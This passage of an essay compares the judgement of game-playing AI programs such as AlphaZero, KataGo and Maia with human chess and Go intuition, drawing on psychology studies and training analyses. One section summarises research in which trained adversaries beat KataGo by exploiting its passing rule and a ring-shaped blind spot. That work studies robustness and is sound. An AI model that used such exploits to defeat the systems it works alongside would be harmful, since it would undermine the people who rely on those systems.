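The opposite view starts from what taste does for a human player. It directs the player's attention to a few promising moves and makes some positions look better than others before the player has calculated why. A policy network and a value head do the same jobs. AlphaGo didn't calculate move 37 to the end of the game, so it relied on a learned judgement of the positions it reached. Search doesn't necessarily count against this view, because people calculate too. In the forum thread *what was so great about move 37*, one participant asks whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move much less creative. The reply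 is that search made the move more likely, and that the question can't be answered until someone defines creativity.

If taste means useful judgement before calculation, these programs have it, and it constantly guides their search. Neither AlphaGo's match nor the puzzle experiments provide evidence that they also have a taste for brilliance, meaning a tendency to choose a surprising move because it is surprising. The puzzle generator did favour surprise, but only because its designers rewarded surprise.

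Endgame tablebases could provide a direct test, because they include positions where a sacrifice and a plain move force mate in the same number of moves. An engine that doesn't favor brilliant moves should choose the sacrifice only as often as the two moves' other features predict. Maia might choose it more often, since it imitates people, who sometimes play showy moves in won games.

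## Where does the comparison with human players fail?

Chess players usually use "intuition" to mean judgement before calculation, so it is natural to compare the prior to a strong player's intuition and the tree search to calculation. The comparison is a fairly good rough account of how the two parts work together, but it explains particular moves much less reliably because people and programs learn so differently.

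### Intuition and calculation in strong players

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess players of different strengths choose a move. World-class players reached good moves much earlier than weaker experts, without considering many more moves. By de Groot's account, the former world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed this to memory. With practice, players learn to recognize groups of pieces, or "chunks", which bring plausible moves to mind. On this theory an expert can usually choose a move after examining fewer than a hundred positions.

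Eye movements fit this account. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, a camera tracked players' eyes while they looked for White's best move. Players with an average rating of 2238 looked at the relevant pieces more than players averaging 1786, and the difference appeared within the first five places they looked.

Strong players also calculate. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that people plan further ahead with practice in a form of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. The team's model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, follows the most promising line and drops branches that score badly. It also overlooks some patterns at random. The team fitted the model to each person's moves and used the length of its principal variation to estimate how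 far ahead that person planned.

Thirty people improved by about 90 Elo points over five sessions. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. Their judgement of positions got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Among 1,000 people who played on their phones, planning also deepened over the first 100 games, but their judgement improved.

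These depths of four to six moves are estimates from a model, and they are greater than the depths people report. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players plan the later moves only loosely. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the result to an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. The game was simple and new to its players, so the balance could be different in chess, where experts have spent years learning patterns.

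AlphaZero's search also gets deeper with training. McGrath and colleagues explain that its early priors are nearly uniform, so the search spreads its simulations over many moves. Once the network gives bad moves low priors, the same number of simulations can search the good lines more deeply. The comparison with human players holds here, since better judgement about which moves to ignore leaves more time for the rest.

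### Millions of games and no teacher

AlphaZero learned its chess prior from the searches in 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, or about 1/400 as many. The people in the four-in-a-row study improved measurably in about a hundred games.

AlphaZero also starts with much less knowledge than a human beginner. In McGrath and colleagues' training runs, the network gave every first move roughly the same prior probability for about 25,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 positions, so the network had processed about 100 million positions, counting repeats, before it began to favour the usual opening moves. A teacher can tell a beginner in the first lesson that moving a central pawn is a good way to start.

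People search only briefly when they start learning a game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts newcomers' quick, shallow simulation with a model of an expert, based on the four-in-a-row study, that searches about five moves deep. AlphaZero, however, runs 800 simulations per move throughout training, even in its first game, when its priors and values are meaningless. Training improves only the priors and values that guide the search.

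A person can also apply one good explanation to positions unlike any they have played. A self-play network trains only on visit distributions and results, so what it learns depends heavily on which positions come up. This may be why a network can win games and still fail at puzzles. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that an AlphaZero program played four-in-a-row strongly but failed 93 per cent of puzzles in the same game. The program had not learned some features that are important in human play.

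Adding a value function modelled on human players raised the program's puzzle accuracy by 15 per cent. The program had solved 7 per cent of the puzzles without it, so it reached 22 per cent if the gain is in percentage points, but only about 8 per cent if the gain is relative. Some of the failures might not have changed the result of a game. A puzzle that accepts only the quickest win would count a slower win as a mistake, although AlphaZero's training treats the two as equal.

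### AlphaZero's openings and five centuries of human chess

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's changing opening priors with human games recorded since the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of White's first moves as entropy in bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular moves that would have the same entropy.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
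|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, trained (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down, whereas human players started with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and gradually took up alternatives. AlphaZero's early variety follows directly from its training, which began with random weights and therefore without a preferred move. Human players learned from one another, and the early records cover only a few of them.

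The human figures for the first four centuries are based on only 135 games in the database. The human figures also combine the choices of many players, whereas each AlphaZero figure describes one network. An individual grandmaster might nearly always open the same way even when grandmasters as a group vary their openings. AlphaZero's figures are probably too high for match play, because its priors come from training games with added noise and random move selection.

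A program's strong preference for a move can mean little, because another training run may prefer a different one. In the Ruy Lopez, White develops a bishop to b5 on the third move, and Black's traditional reply is a pawn move to a6. The Berlin defence, a knight move to f6, had a reputation as slightly worse until Kramnik made it respectable at the highest level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two runs gave the Berlin priors of 93 and 89 per cent. The other two gave it 6 and 8 per cent and put nearly all the remaining probability on the pawn move.

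Kramnik could explain why he preferred the Berlin, and other players could argue with his reasons, whereas AlphaZero's preference depended on its random starting weights. The two replies are about equally good, and between equal moves the visit distribution tends to reproduce the existing priors, so a small early preference for one of them can persist. Half the runs hardly considered the Berlin, so it would be misleading to say that AlphaZero discovered its merits sooner than people did.

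Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having successive versions of the program play each other from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, it gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000, the gains were 152 and 123. If positional skill had come later, the second gain should have been larger in the quiet openings than in the tactical ones. It was smaller, although draws were more common in the quiet openings and would have held down the measured gain.

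### Slack moves in won games

In won positions, AlphaGo and the programs modelled on it often play moves that give up points for no apparent reason. Go players call such moves slack, and a human who played them might seem cautious, lazy or condescending. The programs play them because their training counts a win by half a point and a win by fifty points equally, as +1, and so does not favour the larger win.

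Suppose Black is ahead and has two sensible moves. The first settles the last unclear area and wins by about 3 points in 99 per cent of games. The second takes more territory and wins by about 12 points, but only in 98.5 per cent. The values on AlphaZero's scale are 0.98 and 0.97, so a program that counts only wins should choose the first. A spectator would think it had thrown away nine points, but by its own standard it chose the better move because that move is more likely to win.

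A program can also play a slack move because it rates several moves about equally. If five moves all win 99 per cent of the time, any differences between their estimated values may be noise. The visits then follow the priors closely, and training has not pushed those priors towards larger wins. Such a move isn't cautious, because it makes the win no safer.

People care about the margin partly because it protects them from their own later mistakes. A ten-point lead can survive a five-point blunder. A stronger player needs less of that protection. The win-only target also affects play in losing positions. Because a program isn't penalized for losing by more, it may try a desperate move that will lose another twenty points if the opponent answers correctly.

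Wu changed this in KataGo by adding a score term to the search. The program maximizes its winning chance plus a smaller reward for the expected margin, and the reward levels off for large margins. Suppose, for illustration, that each point is worth 0.002. In the example above, the safe move is then worth 0.98 + 0.006 = 0.986 and the larger win 0.97 + 0.024 = 0.994, so KataGo would take the extra territory. If the larger win succeeded only 95 per cent of the time, its total would be 0.95 + 0.024 = 0.974, and KataGo would play safe. The score term therefore discourages moves that waste points but still lets the program give up points for safety. Because it changes the visit distribution, it also changes the priors learned from it.

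### Fixation on a familiar idea

A related mismatch affects well-known experiments on how familiar ideas mislead chess players, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes how Pertti Saariluoma demonstrated the effect in 1990. He gave 12 players four problems solvable by a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The next problem also allowed a smothered mate but had two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 players missed both shorter solutions.

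In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Only 11 per cent of their answers were the better solution. He gave another six players nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69 per cent of their answers were the less familiar solution. Players were clearly capable of finding it, so the familiar solution must have hindered the first group.

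In experiments by Bilalić and colleagues, a familiar but inferior solution reduced experts' problem-solving to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in the strongest experts. Their eye-tracking study, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), suggests that the effect is hard to escape because a player's first idea steers attention towards information that supports it, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

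Human players sometimes find a better move despite seeing a familiar one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used positions in which the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar move. When the familiar move was good but not best, some experts gradually looked away from it and found the better move, while others kept looking at it and played it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

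A high prior resembles a person's familiar first idea, but PUCT eventually tries the moves it has neglected. Suppose one move has a prior of 90 per cent and an average value of 0.5, and a better move has a prior of 2 per cent. With c = 2 and unvisited moves counted as 0, the search tries the better move after about 240 visits. If the network then values the resulting position at 0.9, the search switches to that move immediately. The network evaluates the position directly, so the first move's high prior doesn't bias the evaluation the way a first idea biases a person's attention.

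This advantage depends on having enough visits, and a search of 100 simulations would never try the better move in this example.

Saariluoma's smothered-mate problem would be an unfair test of a program like AlphaZero. The shorter solution is better by the standards of chess problems, but both win, and AlphaZero's training rewards them equally. Choosing the longer mate every time would therefore not show that the program was fixated on the familiar solution. A fair test would need a familiar move that only draws and an unfamiliar one that wins.

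### Beating KataGo with bad Go

More search doesn't help much if the value head misjudges every position along the way. Wang and colleagues found such a weakness in KataGo by keeping its network fixed and training adversaries, programs meant only to beat it. When an adversary searched, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network, so it learned to expect KataGo's moves rather than a good player's. The adversaries began with random weights and practised against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before facing the latest one.

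The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules that KataGo learned under give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's area, and when KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary also passed and won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's.

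Human players usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, so many would consider this a technicality, but it was a mistake under KataGo's own rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a second adversary against the repaired version.

The second adversary beat KataGo on the board by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, surrounding the ring, and capturing it before KataGo detected the danger. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than any human, it lost 1,007 of 1,052. Even with ten million visits, the version without the passing rule lost 72 per cent of its games. Yet amateurs could beat this adversary, because apart from the trick it played poorly. Human experts also learned the method and used it without computer help to beat several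 leading programs.

The results show that beating a much stronger player doesn't always require playing well in general. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo scale can't represent this cycle because it gives each player a single rating.

The most likely cause is a gap in self-play experience. An opponent that copies KataGo's preferences will seldom surround a huge ring while neglecting the rest of the board. Random noise seldom produces such a plan either, because it requires many unlikely moves in a row. If the attack needed ten moves, each of which the program would play 5 per cent of the time, it would occur in about one game in ten trillion. The network then has almost no examples to learn from that show the ring is in danger.

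The ring shape may also matter because it could make KataGo miscount eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that the opponent can't fill. A group of stones with two eyes is safe. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may count the same eye more than once as the information travels around the ring. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It would explain why longer searches fail, since the network would rate the group as safe in every position before the capture.

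Wang and colleagues report that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo trained against such adversaries. A person who fell for the trick could avoid losing that way again after one explanation, by counting the ring's eyes. KataGo can't be corrected with an explanation, and training on many more examples did not teach it the general rule.

Nobody has tested a professional player under the same conditions as KataGo. The adversary trained against a fixed version of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and it could query KataGo's network about any position. Human players may have blind spots that a similar process would find, but the attack would be harder to develop because people's oversights vary from day to day and people learn between games.

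### Maia and human training targets

Self-play produces these differences, and a network of the same design can play much more like people if it learns from their games. Monroe and colleagues show this with Chessformer. One version learned from Leela's search and became Leela's current network, while another learned from blitz games on Lichess and became Maia-3.

Researchers measured how often a model's first choice matched the move a person had played in 884,049 positions. They excluded the first ten moves of each game and moves made with little time left. Allie, in the table, is a competing model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

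| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Search hardly helped Allie predict people's moves, although it adds hundreds of Elo points to a program built to win. Blitz players have little time to calculate, so search might improve its predictions more in slower games.

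The earlier positions in a game helped more. Maia-3 takes the current position and the previous seven as input, and its accuracy fell substantially without the earlier ones. People follow plans, so their recent moves give clues to what they will do next. A perfect player would need only the current position and a few details such as castling rights and repetition.

Monroe and colleagues didn't test how well Leela's priors predict human moves, so their results don't show how much of Maia-3's accuracy comes from training on human games. The AlphaGo Zero experiment is more direct evidence, because its human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than a self-play network of the same design. A high prior in Maia is therefore an estimate of human intuition.

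### When is a program "cautious"?

Games would be hard to discuss without words such as "cautious" and "likes". These words are fair descriptions of a program's behaviour if they predict its choices better than its objective does.

A Go program that counts only wins should play safe when it is ahead if a safe move would win 97 per cent of the time and a risky one 95 per cent. When it is behind, it should take the risk if the safe move would win 5 per cent of the time and the risky one 8 per cent. Anyone who watched only the games it won would call it cautious, and would wrongly expect it to play the safe move when it was losing.

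To test whether a program is cautious, a researcher could collect several hundred positions with one safe move and one risky move, including positions where the program is ahead, level and behind. A stronger engine, or the same engine with a much longer search, would estimate the chance of winning after each move. The researcher would then measure how much better the risky move has to be before the program chooses it half the time. If that margin is close to zero whether the program is ahead, level or behind, the program is simply maximizing its chance of winning. If the margin is consistently, say, three percentage points, even when the program is behind, it is fair to call the program cautious, and the margin measures how cautious it is.

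The independent estimates are essential because a program with a long search nearly always plays the move it values most. By its own estimates, it would rarely appear to choose a worse move for safety. It might be cautious because it undervalues risky positions.

The same method works for "likes". A program that likes bishops should keep them even when exchanging them is slightly better. A claim about AlphaZero in general, rather than one trained network, should also hold when somebody trains the program again from new random weights. The claim that AlphaZero likes the Berlin defence fails that test, because two of its four training runs preferred the pawn move.
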